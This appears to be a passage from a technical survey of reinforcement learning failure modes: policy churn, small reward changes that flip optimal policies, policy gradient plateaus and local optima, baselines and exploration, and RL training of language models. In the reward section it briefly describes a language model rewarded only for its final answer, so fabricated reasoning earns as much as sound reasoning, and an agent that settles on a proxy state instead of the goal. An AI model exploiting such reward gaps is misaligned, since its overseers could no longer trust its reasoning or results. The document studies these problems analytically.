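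In large networks, small gaps between action values and shared weights make the greedy policy change often. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared the greedy actions of deep Q-learning agents before and after single updates on 15 Atari games. One update to a Double DQN changed the greedy action in about 9% of the states sampled from the replay buffer. For R2D2, a recurrent agent with a different training setup, it was about 6%.

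The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full training run.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It persisted when the data came from a fixed policy and when the network learned from complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear layer on fixed features, and substantially when they used an update that widens action gaps. They concluded that the most likely cause is noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

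Much of this churn has little effect on the score. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after the agent had reached near-optimal play. Many choices don't matter, for example when the ball is far away or when two sequences of moves lead to the same place. A high rate of change therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is poor.

Churn can help an agent explore. In many games, Double DQN still learned well when Schaul and colleagues removed its random actions after the first 2% of training. When they also made it choose actions using a target network that changed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

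Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe a cycle in which unintended changes to the values alter the policy, and unintended changes to the policy bias the next value updates. To reduce this churn, they added a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of data. The penalty improved Double DQN on simplified Atari games and PPO on most of the simulated robots they tested. With a PPO network four times the usual width, it raised the average return on a four-legged robot from about 3,014 to 4,917.

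The two sets of results are compatible. Schaul and colleagues found that agents kept most of the exploration benefit when the acting network changed only about once every 1,000 updates, so ordinary training produces much more churn than exploration needs. Tang and Berseth's penalty helped on most tasks when agents learned from a fixed dataset, which involves no exploration. It raised implicit Q-learning's score from 54 to 72 in one maze but made no clear difference in the largest maze with varied data.

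Small value differences can also lead separate training runs to different behaviour, even when their returns are similar. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) prove that two runs have similar action probabilities if both choose actions through a softmax whose temperature is proportional to the largest difference between their Q-values. In practice, they replace that difference with the disagreement between the two critics in a single run, which makes the policy more random in states where the critics disagree. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, the method made policies from different runs much more alike and roughly halved the variance in returns, although learning needed somewhat more data.

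### Small changes in the reward

A change in the reward can also flip a ranking. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that if no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no optimal Q-value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, but a reward change, however small, can still change which policy is best. In the corridor, the first moves tie when the reward for "near" is 1.62. Lowering that reward to 1.61 makes "far" the only best choice, and raising it to 1.63 makes "near" the only one.

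Xu's proof assumes a discount factor below 1, compact sets of states and actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously. Any finite environment meets the conditions on states, actions and continuity. The proof of the jump also assumes a state with several, but finitely many, equally good actions.

A jump in behaviour may cause only a small loss of return. If the reward changes by at most $\delta$ at each step, each policy's return shifts by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so a policy that is optimal for the changed reward loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ under the original one. The jump matters most when the designer cares about something that the reward leaves out. Xu's main example is a language model rewarded only for its final answer, so sound and fabricated reasoning earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. Rewarding randomness in the policy removes the jumps but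 lowers the return somewhat.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider reward functions that reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it. Their example has three states, and performance is the average reward per step, without discounting. An agent stays in a common state, where the reward is 0, until an attempt to leave succeeds. It then passes through an intermediate state with reward $-1$, reaches a goal state with reward $M$, and returns to the common state.

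Suppose $M$ is 100 and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.01. Repeating the cycle earns about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly assigns 5 to the intermediate state, staying there appears to earn 5 per step and repeating the cycle only about 1.03. The optimal policy for the mistaken reward therefore stays in the intermediate state and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

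Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if $M$ is large enough and leaving the common state is rare enough. The amount is small only relative to $M$, however. The reward for the intermediate state changed by 6, more than the loss of about 2 per step. They assume a unique optimal policy, and their theorem covers only this three-state example.

### Finding the states where the ranking is in doubt

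To judge whether value errors affect a particular agent, compare the errors with the gaps in the states it visits:

1. Run the policy with almost no exploration, sample states from the episodes, and record the two highest Q-values in each. Their difference is the estimated action gap.
2. In some of these states, restart the simulator, force each of the two actions in turn, and let the policy continue. Subtract the difference between the average returns from the estimated gap. This gives the error in the gap, without any error that both actions share.
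3. Mark every state whose estimated gap is smaller than the errors typically found in step 2. If a reliable limit $e$ on the error of each estimate is available, an estimated gap above $2e$ guarantees that the ranking is correct.
4. Start with the marked states that the agent visits most often, and run more rollouts there.

The last step can require many rollouts. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a gap of 0.1 from zero at two standard errors takes about 800 rollouts of each action, while a gap of 1 takes about eight. Resolving a tiny gap is rarely worthwhile in a state the agent seldom visits.

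If the forced action yields a higher return than the agent's own choice, switching to it in that state improves the policy. Even if it yields less, it may still be the better action under $Q^*$, because the current policy may act poorly after taking it. The two actions with the highest estimates can also both be poor, so forcing some lower-ranked actions is useful too.

Without a simulator, the error can be estimated from how much two separately trained networks disagree about the gap, although this misses mistakes that both networks make. Another check that takes little compute is to compare the greedy actions of copies of the network saved shortly before the end of training. States where these actions differ are worth inspecting, but in many of them the choice will hardly affect the return.

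Suppose an agent in the corridor estimates 1.05 for "near" and 1.20 for "far", and the gap between "on" and "quit" is at least 1.6 in both later states. If the typical error in a gap is 0.5, only the start state is in doubt. The corridor has no randomness, so one rollout of each first move is enough to compare them. If the agent chooses "on" twice after "far", the return is 1 for "near" and 1.62 for "far". The agent was right to prefer "far", although it estimated the gap at 0.15 instead of 0.62.

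## Policy gradients that stop at a poor policy

A policy gradient method can stop at a poor policy even with the exact value of every action under its current policy. It may have reached a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better policy exists. Or it may be on a plateau, where small changes would still help but the gradient is so small that training appears to have stopped. With exact gradients, further training eventually leads off a plateau, but not out of a local optimum.

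### The policy gradient theorem

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s \Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)\Big] \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The factor in square brackets is the current policy's discounted number of visits to state $s$. A state that the policy never reaches contributes nothing, however badly the policy would act there. The action values in the formula are also calculated as if the agent will keep behaving as it does now.

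Both features matter in the three-state corridor. Let $p$ be the probability of "far" in the start state, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of "on" in the two corridor states. The expected return is $1 - p + 1.62\,p\,q_1 q_2$, and its gradient has three parts:

| Probability | Discounted visits to the state | Value of the action minus value of the alternative | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
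| $p$ | 1 | $1.62\,q_1q_2 - 1$ | $1.62\,q_1q_2 - 1$ |
| $q_1$ | $0.9\,p$ | $1.8\,q_2$ | $1.62\,p\,q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | $0.81\,p\,q_1$ | $2$ | $1.62\,p\,q_1$ |

If both corridor probabilities start at the same value $q$, they stay equal, and the return is $1 - p + 1.62\,p\,q^2$. Raising $p$ increases the return only if $q$ is above about 0.786. Raising $q$ always increases it, but the gradient with respect to $q$ is proportional to $p$.

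The simplest algorithm, projected gradient ascent, adds a small multiple of the gradient to each probability and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If it starts at $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the gradient is initially −0.595 for $p$ and 0.162 for each corridor probability. By the time $p$ reaches 0, $q$ has risen only to about 0.53. From then on, the agent always takes "near" and earns 1.

When $p$ and $q$ both start at 0.5, $p$ also falls at first, to about 0.24. But $q$ passes 0.786 before $p$ gets close to zero, and the agent ends at the optimal return of 1.62. With the same reward, algorithm and starting $q$, the agent ends at the poor policy if $p$ starts below about 0.44.

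### Why softmax turns the trap into a plateau

Neural policies usually output a number for each action, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(s,a')}}.$$

A softmax probability never reaches 0. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of "far" against "near", its gradient is $p(1-p)(1.62\,q^2 - 1)$. This gradient shrinks with $p$ as "far" becomes rare, so $p$ falls more and more slowly, staying roughly proportional to one over the number of updates. Meanwhile $q$ rises at a rate proportional to $p$. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, these increases eventually carry $q$ past 0.786, where the gradient turns positive and $p$ starts to recover.

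When $p$ starts at 0.2 and $q$ at 0.5, the probability of "far" falls to about 0.05 before it starts to rise. With a step size of 0.1, this takes about 740 updates. If $q$ starts at 0.1 instead, the probability of "far" falls below $10^{-19}$ before rising. The agent would still reach the optimum in theory, but no real training run would last long enough for it to do so.

### What is proved when every state has its own parameters

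*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the optimal policy. The proof assumes exact gradients, a small enough step size, and a positive probability of starting an episode in every state. The corridor doesn't meet the last condition, because every episode begins in the start state. If some episodes began in the corridor states, "on" would gain probability there even at $p = 0$, and "far" would then become worth taking.

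Agarwal and colleagues measure the problem with a mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often the current policy does. For policies that store action probabilities directly, they show that the return falls short of the optimum by at most this coefficient times the largest improvement that the gradient predicts. So a small gradient guarantees a good policy only if the coefficient is moderate. In the corridor, the coefficient is 10 at $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, and infinite at $p = 0$.

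They also show that the return can be nearly flat when all episodes begin at one end of a long chain. Each state has four actions, and only one of them leads towards the single reward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient of the return on a chain of about 1,000 states is smaller than $10^{-119}$, even though the return is at least 125 below the optimum. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same chain efficiently, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

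*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under the same condition on starting states, the loss after $t$ updates is at most a constant divided by $t$. The constant includes a factor of $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that an optimal action has in any state at any time during training. If $c$ is 0.001, this factor is a million.

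The result can fail without the condition on starting states. Mei and colleagues describe an environment in which each state leads only back to itself. If no episode starts in a given state, the gradient for that state is always zero and the agent never learns to act there.

Even good starting conditions don't guarantee a reasonable training time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed environments with at most three actions per state. Episodes start in every state with equal probability, the first policy chooses uniformly at random, and the gradients are exact. The number of updates needed to bring the average loss down to 0.07 is nevertheless at least

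$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

The delay compounds along a chain of key states. The number of updates it takes to learn each one is at least about the 1.5th power of the number for the key state two earlier. Ignoring constants, if one key state takes 1,000 updates, the key state two later takes at least about 32,000, and continuing in steps of two gives 5.6 million, 13 billion and $1.5 \times 10^{15}$. The corridor has a mild form of this dependence, since "far" loses probability until the agent has learned the later moves. Li and colleagues built their environments to be hard, so the result is a worst case and doesn't predict the training time of a typical task.

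### How a second-best action holds on

A plateau can form even with a single state. Consider a bandit, a problem with one state and one choice per episode, whose three actions (arms) have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. For a softmax policy, the gradient for each logit is the arm's probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy is almost certain of the second-best arm:

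| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.116 | 0.0003 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.9796 | 0.016 | 0.0156 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.0179 | −0.884 | −0.0159 |

The best arm has by far the largest advantage, but the gradient multiplies that advantage by the arm's tiny probability. The worst arm lowers the average reward to 0.884, which gives the second-best arm a small positive advantage, and that advantage is multiplied by a probability close to 1. The second-best arm's logit therefore grows about 55 times as fast as the best arm's, and the best arm's probability falls. The best arm's probability starts to rise relative to the second-best arm's only once the best arm is about 4.5 times as likely as the worst. By then the best arm is so rare that its logit hardly moves.

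Mei and colleagues trained a policy on a similar bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, from two different starting points. Both gave the worst arm a probability of 0.94. When the policy started with a probability of 0.05 on the best arm and 0.01 on the second-best, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best arm and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

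### Local optima when the policy is restricted

The convergence theorems assume that the policy can change its behaviour in one state without affecting any other. A small network can't always do this, and neither can an agent that receives the same observation in several states. True local optima can then appear even if episodes can start in any state.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses a two-state example to explain one reason policy gradients can stop at a poor policy. The example uses costs, so lower is better. Staying in the left state costs 1 per step, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of episodes start on the left. The policy can't distinguish the states, so it goes right with the same probability $\theta$ in both.

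Always going right has an expected cost of 1.2, compared with 5.4 for always going left. Yet always going left is a local optimum, and gradient descent ends there from any $\theta$ below about 0.32. Under the policy gradient theorem, the value of "right" is calculated by taking one step to the right and then following the current policy. From the left state, moving over adds a cost of 2 and coming back adds another 2, for a total of 6.8 instead of 5. One step to the right reduces the cost by 1.2 if the agent is already in the right state, but a policy that always goes left is hardly ever there.

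The benefit comes from going right several times in a row. If each step goes right with a small probability $\theta$, two such steps have a probability of about $\theta^2$, whose derivative is zero at $\theta = 0$. A policy with a separate probability for each state would first learn to stay in the right-hand state, and moving there would then increase the return. The restricted agent can also represent the best possible policy, always going right, so it does not get stuck for lack of a good policy.

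Teams of agents that each control their own action have a similar problem. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give a particularly simple case. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$. They receive 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

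The gradient is $3q - 1$ for $p$ and $3p - 1$ for $q$. If both probabilities start below 1/3, both fall to 0, and the team earns 1 instead of 2. This is a strict local optimum, because every small change lowers the reward. Unvisited states can't be the cause, because there is only one state and both agents observe it fully. Softmax parameters don't help, because both gradients stay negative as the probabilities fall. A single policy over the four pairs of actions would avoid this optimum because it could move probability directly from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$, while separate agents have to pass through mismatched choices that earn nothing.

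Some policies trained on logged data are harder to optimize when there are many actions. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2026) studied softmax policies for choices such as which film to recommend. They showed that some problems have plateaus whose length grows in proportion to the number of actions, and that the number of local optima can grow exponentially. Limiting the policy to actions that appear in the data shortened the search, but the objective remained non-concave.

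### Remedies and what they change

The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient by how strongly each parameter affects the policy's action probabilities. For a softmax table, this cancels both the number of visits and the action's probability, leaving the update

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\, A^\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ minus the policy's average value in state $s$. Rare actions in rarely visited states now change as fast as common ones. In the corridor, from $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the probability of "far" falls only to about 0.16 before it recovers, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary softmax gradient.

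Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size and rewards between 0 and 1, this method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return after at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates. At $\gamma = 0.99$, getting within 1 of the optimum takes at most 20,000 updates, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO, which builds on the natural gradient, succeeds in practice. But the theorem assumes exact advantages, and an agent that never enters the corridor has no data for estimating them. The method also doesn't fix the two-agent problem, where the true advantage of $a$ is negative for each agent.

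DeWeese and Qu's $k$-step policy gradient changes the objective instead. The agent draws a complete deterministic policy at random, follows it for $k$ steps, then draws another, so the gradient can credit several coordinated actions together. In the two-state example, going right three times has a cost of 5.07 instead of 5 from the left state, and 3.07 instead of 6 from the right state. The decrease from the right state outweighs the increase from the left, so the local optimum disappears at $k = 3$.

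The same value of $k$ would remove the trap in the corridor, where episodes last at most three steps. The expected return would be a weighted average over eight complete plans, and moving probability to "far", "on", "on" would always raise it. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states, and the gradient takes more computation as $k$ grows.

DeWeese and Qu prove that every point where the $k$-step method can stop has an average cost within $8\gamma^k g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of the best deterministic policy in the class, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest single-step cost. This bound is loose for small $k$. At $k = 3$ it allows a gap of 41 in the two-state example, where no policy can cost more than 10. They tested the method only on small examples, so it is not yet known how well it works with large networks.

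In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) reweight each action in the update according to its "delight", which is its advantage multiplied by the negative logarithm of its probability. This preserves most of the influence of rare actions with positive advantages and removes that of rare actions with negative advantages. The limiting version leaves out every action with a negative advantage. For the bandit in the table above, this removes the worst arm's term, and the best arm's logit then grows about six times as fast as the second-best arm's.

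Mei and Osband prove that the limiting version converges to the optimum in bandits and in tabular problems where the agent keeps reaching every state. When the policy starts near a poor action, the time it takes to escape grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the best arm. They also tested the ordinary version on a network that classified images of handwritten digits for a reward. They first spent between 1 and 10,000 steps training the network to give the same wrong answer to every image, then trained it on the reward for 10,000 steps. The standard policy gradient's final error rose steadily with the amount of wrong training, while the new method's stayed flat.

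The modified update is no longer the gradient of the return, so it can lead to a worse policy when states share parameters. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, an action earns 10 in one state and −100 in another, the two states are equally likely, and the policy must take the action with the same probability in both. The ordinary gradient correctly lowers this probability to 0. The limiting version of the modified update leaves out the large loss and settles at 1/11, for an average return of about −4.1.

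### What the returns of neural policies look like

A neural policy has too many parameters to plot its return in full, so researchers usually vary the weights along one or two directions. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) did this for 27 widely used environments. In many of them, moving in the direction of the policy gradient frequently led to a cliff, a sudden large drop in return. Updates from A2C, an older policy gradient algorithm, often went off these cliffs into regions of low reward, while PPO avoided them. A run can therefore end at a poor policy because a step was too large, even if the gradient pointed toward higher return.

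In some control tasks there may be no useful gradient. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) considers chaotic systems, in which tiny differences between trajectories grow exponentially even though the trajectories stay within bounds. The return can then be a fractal function of the policy's parameters, rough at every scale, with no direction that reliably leads to improvement. This can happen even if the environment and the policy are deterministic.

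Plots along random directions can be misleading. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) found a rugged surface with many local optima for a simulated arm controlled through its joint torques, which might explain why the agent learned poorly. But the paper warns that such plots don't always explain performance, partly because the data change as the policy does. A policy at a peak in a plot of two directions may also be able to improve along one of the thousands of directions the plot leaves out.

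Shared weights can also create plateaus when the agent gathers its own data, according to *Ray Interference* (2019). The parts of a task that the agent already does well produce more of the learning signal, so it tends to learn one part at a time. In one of the paper's small bandit models, half of the runs that began at a performance of 0.2 reached a plateau where learning was at least ten times slower than necessary.

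*RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether stalled policies are at local optima. The agent reads a sequence of symbols, combines them one by one using a fixed multiplication table, and receives a reward of 1 only if its final answer is correct. Rubin and Ringel prove that if the policy has separate parameters for every time step and the inputs are uniformly random, there is a path from any policy to a perfect one along which the reward never falls.

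Exact policy updates still often failed, because parts of the path were flat. The corridor also has a flat stretch. At $p = 0$ and $q = 0.53$, raising $q$ to 0.8 doesn't change the return, but raising $p$ after that improves it. Because the gradient for $q$ is zero, gradient ascent never raises $q$. In Rubin and Ringel's tasks, a random search that also accepted changes with no effect on the reward reached near-perfect policies. True barriers appeared when the policy had to use the same parameters at every time step or received correlated inputs. With shared parameters the barriers were common but tiny, and with correlated inputs they were large but affected only about 12% of starting points.

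Rubin and Ringel then checked whether a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, could follow such a path. They trained it to reproduce successive policies along the path and measured the reward on the straight line between each consecutive pair of weight settings. In 159 of 180 steps the reward never dropped, and in the others it dropped by at most 0.002. However, transformers trained from scratch on the reward failed on all but the shortest sequences unless they received an unusually strong bonus for random behaviour. The task is artificial, but the results show that training can stall even when there is a route to a perfect policy along which the reward barely drops.

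### Telling a local optimum from a plateau

A learning curve can be flat and the gradient small either because no action is much better than the policy's own choices, or because the policy rarely takes the better actions or rarely visits the states where they are available. Measuring the factors of the gradient separately is more informative. An action's advantage can be estimated by forcing the action once in a state, following the policy afterward, and comparing the return with that of rollouts where the policy makes every choice from the same state. Unlike the gradient, this estimate is not multiplied by the action's probability or by the number of visits to the state.

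If the policy can treat every state separately, a poor policy always has an action with a positive advantage in some state. Otherwise its values would satisfy the Bellman optimality equation and the policy would be optimal. If the policy visits that state, it is on a plateau because it gives the action a small probability. If it hardly ever reaches the state, the tester can start some episodes there and resume training.

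The second case applies in the corridor when $p$ is almost 0 and $q$ is 0.53. "Far" has an advantage of about −0.55, so testing only the start state would suggest a local optimum. But in the first corridor state, "on" has an advantage of about 0.45. Once training from that state and the next raises $q$ above 0.786, the advantage of "far" becomes positive too.

For a restricted policy, positive advantages are not enough to show that the policy can improve, because making an action with a positive advantage more likely may make the policy worse in other states. The tester can copy the policy into a larger network, or give it the missing observations, and continue training with small steps. If the return then rises steadily, the restriction was probably limiting it. For a team of agents, the equivalent test is to change several agents' actions together. In the two-agent example, changing either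 agent's choice alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0, while changing both raises it to 2.

If a better policy with the same architecture is available, one can also measure the return along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A steady rise shows that no barrier separates them. A dip is weaker evidence of a barrier, because a curved path may avoid it. On the straight line from $p = 0$, $q = 0.53$ to the optimal policy, the return falls from 1 to about 0.92 before it rises to 1.62, but it never drops if $q$ is raised first and $p$ afterwards.

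Another useful test is to change the update rule but keep the same network. Suppose a softmax agent in the corridor has learned to choose "on" almost always, and the probability of "far" has fallen to $10^{-19}$. With the ordinary gradient, it would take more than $10^{19}$ updates to make "far" as likely as "near". With natural gradient updates that each change the log-odds by a tenth of the difference in value, it would take about 700, provided the values come from episodes in which the tester forces the agent to choose "far".

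## Testing whether exploration limited the result

A reward that the agent never collects cannot affect training. It never appears in a Q-learning target or a sampled return, so it cannot make the actions that lead to it more likely. If two reward functions differ only at states the agent never visits, training on either one with the same random seed produces the same network.

### A reward that random actions almost never reach

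In a 20-state variant of Park and colleagues' combination lock, with two actions in each state, a wrong action now ends the episode with no reward, and the twentieth correct action gives a reward of 1. A policy that chooses actions uniformly at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never reached the reward.

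The exact policy gradient raises the log-odds of each correct action from the start, but at a rate of only about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. An agent that learns from samples estimates this gradient by multiplying each episode's return by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. While every return is 0, the estimate is exactly zero, no matter how many episodes are averaged. A table of Q-values that starts at zero also stays at zero. The learning curve is as flat as it would be at a local optimum, but here it is flat because the agent has not yet sampled a nonzero return.

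Each additional choice doubles the wait before the agent opens the lock. A better starting policy makes it much shorter. If the agent starts with a 90% chance of choosing the correct action in every state, it opens the lock in 12% of episodes. A small reward for each correct choice would also help, but it would change the specified reward.

### How a few lucky samples settle the policy

Sampling can also mislead an agent that can easily reach every reward, because the agent sees results only for the actions it picks. If early samples raise the probability of a worse action, later samples contain more of that action and fewer of the better one, which can make the mistake worse.

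Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrate this with a two-armed bandit. The better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. The policy pulls the better arm with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and learns by natural policy gradient. Before each update, the algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and researchers normally use one to reduce noise. With step size $\alpha$, a single pull changes $\theta$ by

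$$\frac{\alpha(1-b)}{p} \ \text{ for the better arm}, \qquad \frac{\alpha b}{1-p} \ \text{ for the worse arm}.$$

With $b = -1$, the average change is $2\alpha - \alpha = \alpha$, which always favours the better arm. But a reward of 0 is above the baseline of −1, so pulling the worse arm makes it more likely. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the policy starts with a coin flip, an unlucky run develops like this:

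| Pulls of the worse arm in a row | Chance of the better arm on the next pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.3% |

The probability of pulling the worse arm forever is the product 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × …, which levels off at about 0.24, so nearly a quarter of agents would never try the better arm, however long they trained. At a step size of 0.1, the figure drops to about 0.2%. Chung and colleagues ran 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The shares that settled on the worse arm were 5%, 14% and 22%, with the highest at the largest step size.

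A baseline of 0.5 removes the trap. Pulling the worse arm then gives a reward below the baseline, so $\theta$ rises after every pull of either arm. The usual baseline, the policy's average reward, also lies between 0 and 1 here and has the same effect.

A baseline can reduce noise in the updates and still let the agent settle on a worse arm. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the least noise can fall below 0.7, and some of Chung and colleagues' runs settled on the 0.7 arm. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees convergence to the best arm, even though it makes the updates noisier. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards, which is roughly what the agent is trying to learn.

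The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best one in the furthest room. The experiment used exact action values, so value error did not affect the result. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept the policy random for longer and led to better returns, though the returns were still below the optimum.

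*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a committal rate to measure how quickly an algorithm commits to an action. The rate describes how fast the total probability of all other actions falls if the algorithm receives samples of only one action forever. If that probability falls like $1/t^{\kappa}$ after $t$ updates, the rate is $\kappa$.

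A committal rate above 1 for any worse action rules out guaranteed convergence to the best one. If the other actions' probabilities fall like $1/t$, their sum over time is infinite, so the agent eventually tries something else. If they fall like $1/t^2$ or exponentially, the sum is finite and the agent may never try another action. The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, so although it escapes plateaus quickly with exact gradients, it can fail permanently with sampled ones.

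Mei and colleagues also proved that an algorithm cannot both reach the optimum with certainty and converge faster than $1/t$ unless it has outside information that separates the best action from the others. They suggest this is why results from popular methods such as PPO vary so much with the random seed. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems cover noiseless rewards, and Mei and colleagues left open how PPO's limits on the size of each update affect the result.

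Later theory is more favorable to the ordinary gradient. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved that it converges to the best arm at a rate of $1/t$ with a constant step size and noisy rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends convergence to any constant learning rate. But in practice, Chung and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient could stay near the worse arm when the baseline was negative.

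### What each exploration method needs

Preventing commitment keeps the agent trying alternatives, but it doesn't tell the agent which of them lead to a distant reward. The common exploration methods differ mainly in how much outside help they require:

| Method | What it needs | Result on the 20-choice lock | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Nothing | Reward about once in a million episodes | Tasks that need many correct actions in a row |
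| Entropy bonus | A suitable weight | At best the same as random actions | Gives no direction towards the reward |
| Novelty bonus | A measure of how unfamiliar a state is | Advances one state at a time | Endless but irrelevant novelty, such as a noisy screen |
| Optimism | High values that last until the agent tries the action | Reward by episode 21, with a table | Networks, where other updates change untried values |
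| Demonstrations | A person or program that can do the task | Reward on the first correct copy | States the demonstrator never visited |
| Resets to chosen states | A simulator that can restore them | At most 40 episodes, with a table | Tasks with no simulator, or a poor choice of states |

Random actions are enough when the agent soon sees the result of each decision. For bandits, Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline if the agent samples every arm often enough and corrects the updates for the altered sampling. The minimum probability of each arm may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. In the lock, an agent that takes the same precaution will try each first choice many times but will almost never try the complete sequence.

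An entropy bonus adds a reward for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state is $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, which is 0.69 for a coin flip between two actions and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. The bonus can stop a policy from committing early, but even a very strong bonus only keeps the probability of each action in the lock at 50%. Once the agent knows the combination, any remaining randomness reduces its reward. With a 99% chance of making each correct choice, it still misses the reward in 18% of episodes.

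A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it finds the specified reward. A typical bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ counts earlier visits to state $s$. The agent then earns a bonus for reaching the fifth state of the lock for the first time, and it learns the way there before it has to find the sixth. Because the bonus changes the reward the agent trains on, it has to fade during training, and any evaluation should leave it out.

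Optimism encourages exploration through high initial value estimates. Suppose every entry in a table for the lock starts at 1 and each update replaces an entry with its target. An episode without reward must end in a wrong action, whose value drops permanently to 0. There are 20 wrong actions, so the agent finds the reward by the 21st episode. In a neural network, the same updates may also lower the values of untried actions, removing the optimism that would lead the agent to try them.

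Resets break the sequence into short problems. The agent starts in the last state, where it needs at most two attempts, then in the state before it, and so on back to the beginning. In theoretical work, Chi and colleagues describe an even stronger form of access, a generative model that returns a sampled next state for any chosen state and action. This kind of access isn't available with physical robots or live customers.

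### Language models as a test of exploration

Training language models with reinforcement learning shows how far a good starting policy can replace deliberate exploration. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a program checks it, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is 0. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and groups of eight, all eight answers are wrong 99.2% of the time, which makes this a milder version of the combination lock.

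The usual test for new abilities is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as solved at $k = 256$. If training only makes such rare successes more common, pass@1 rises but pass@256 hardly changes.

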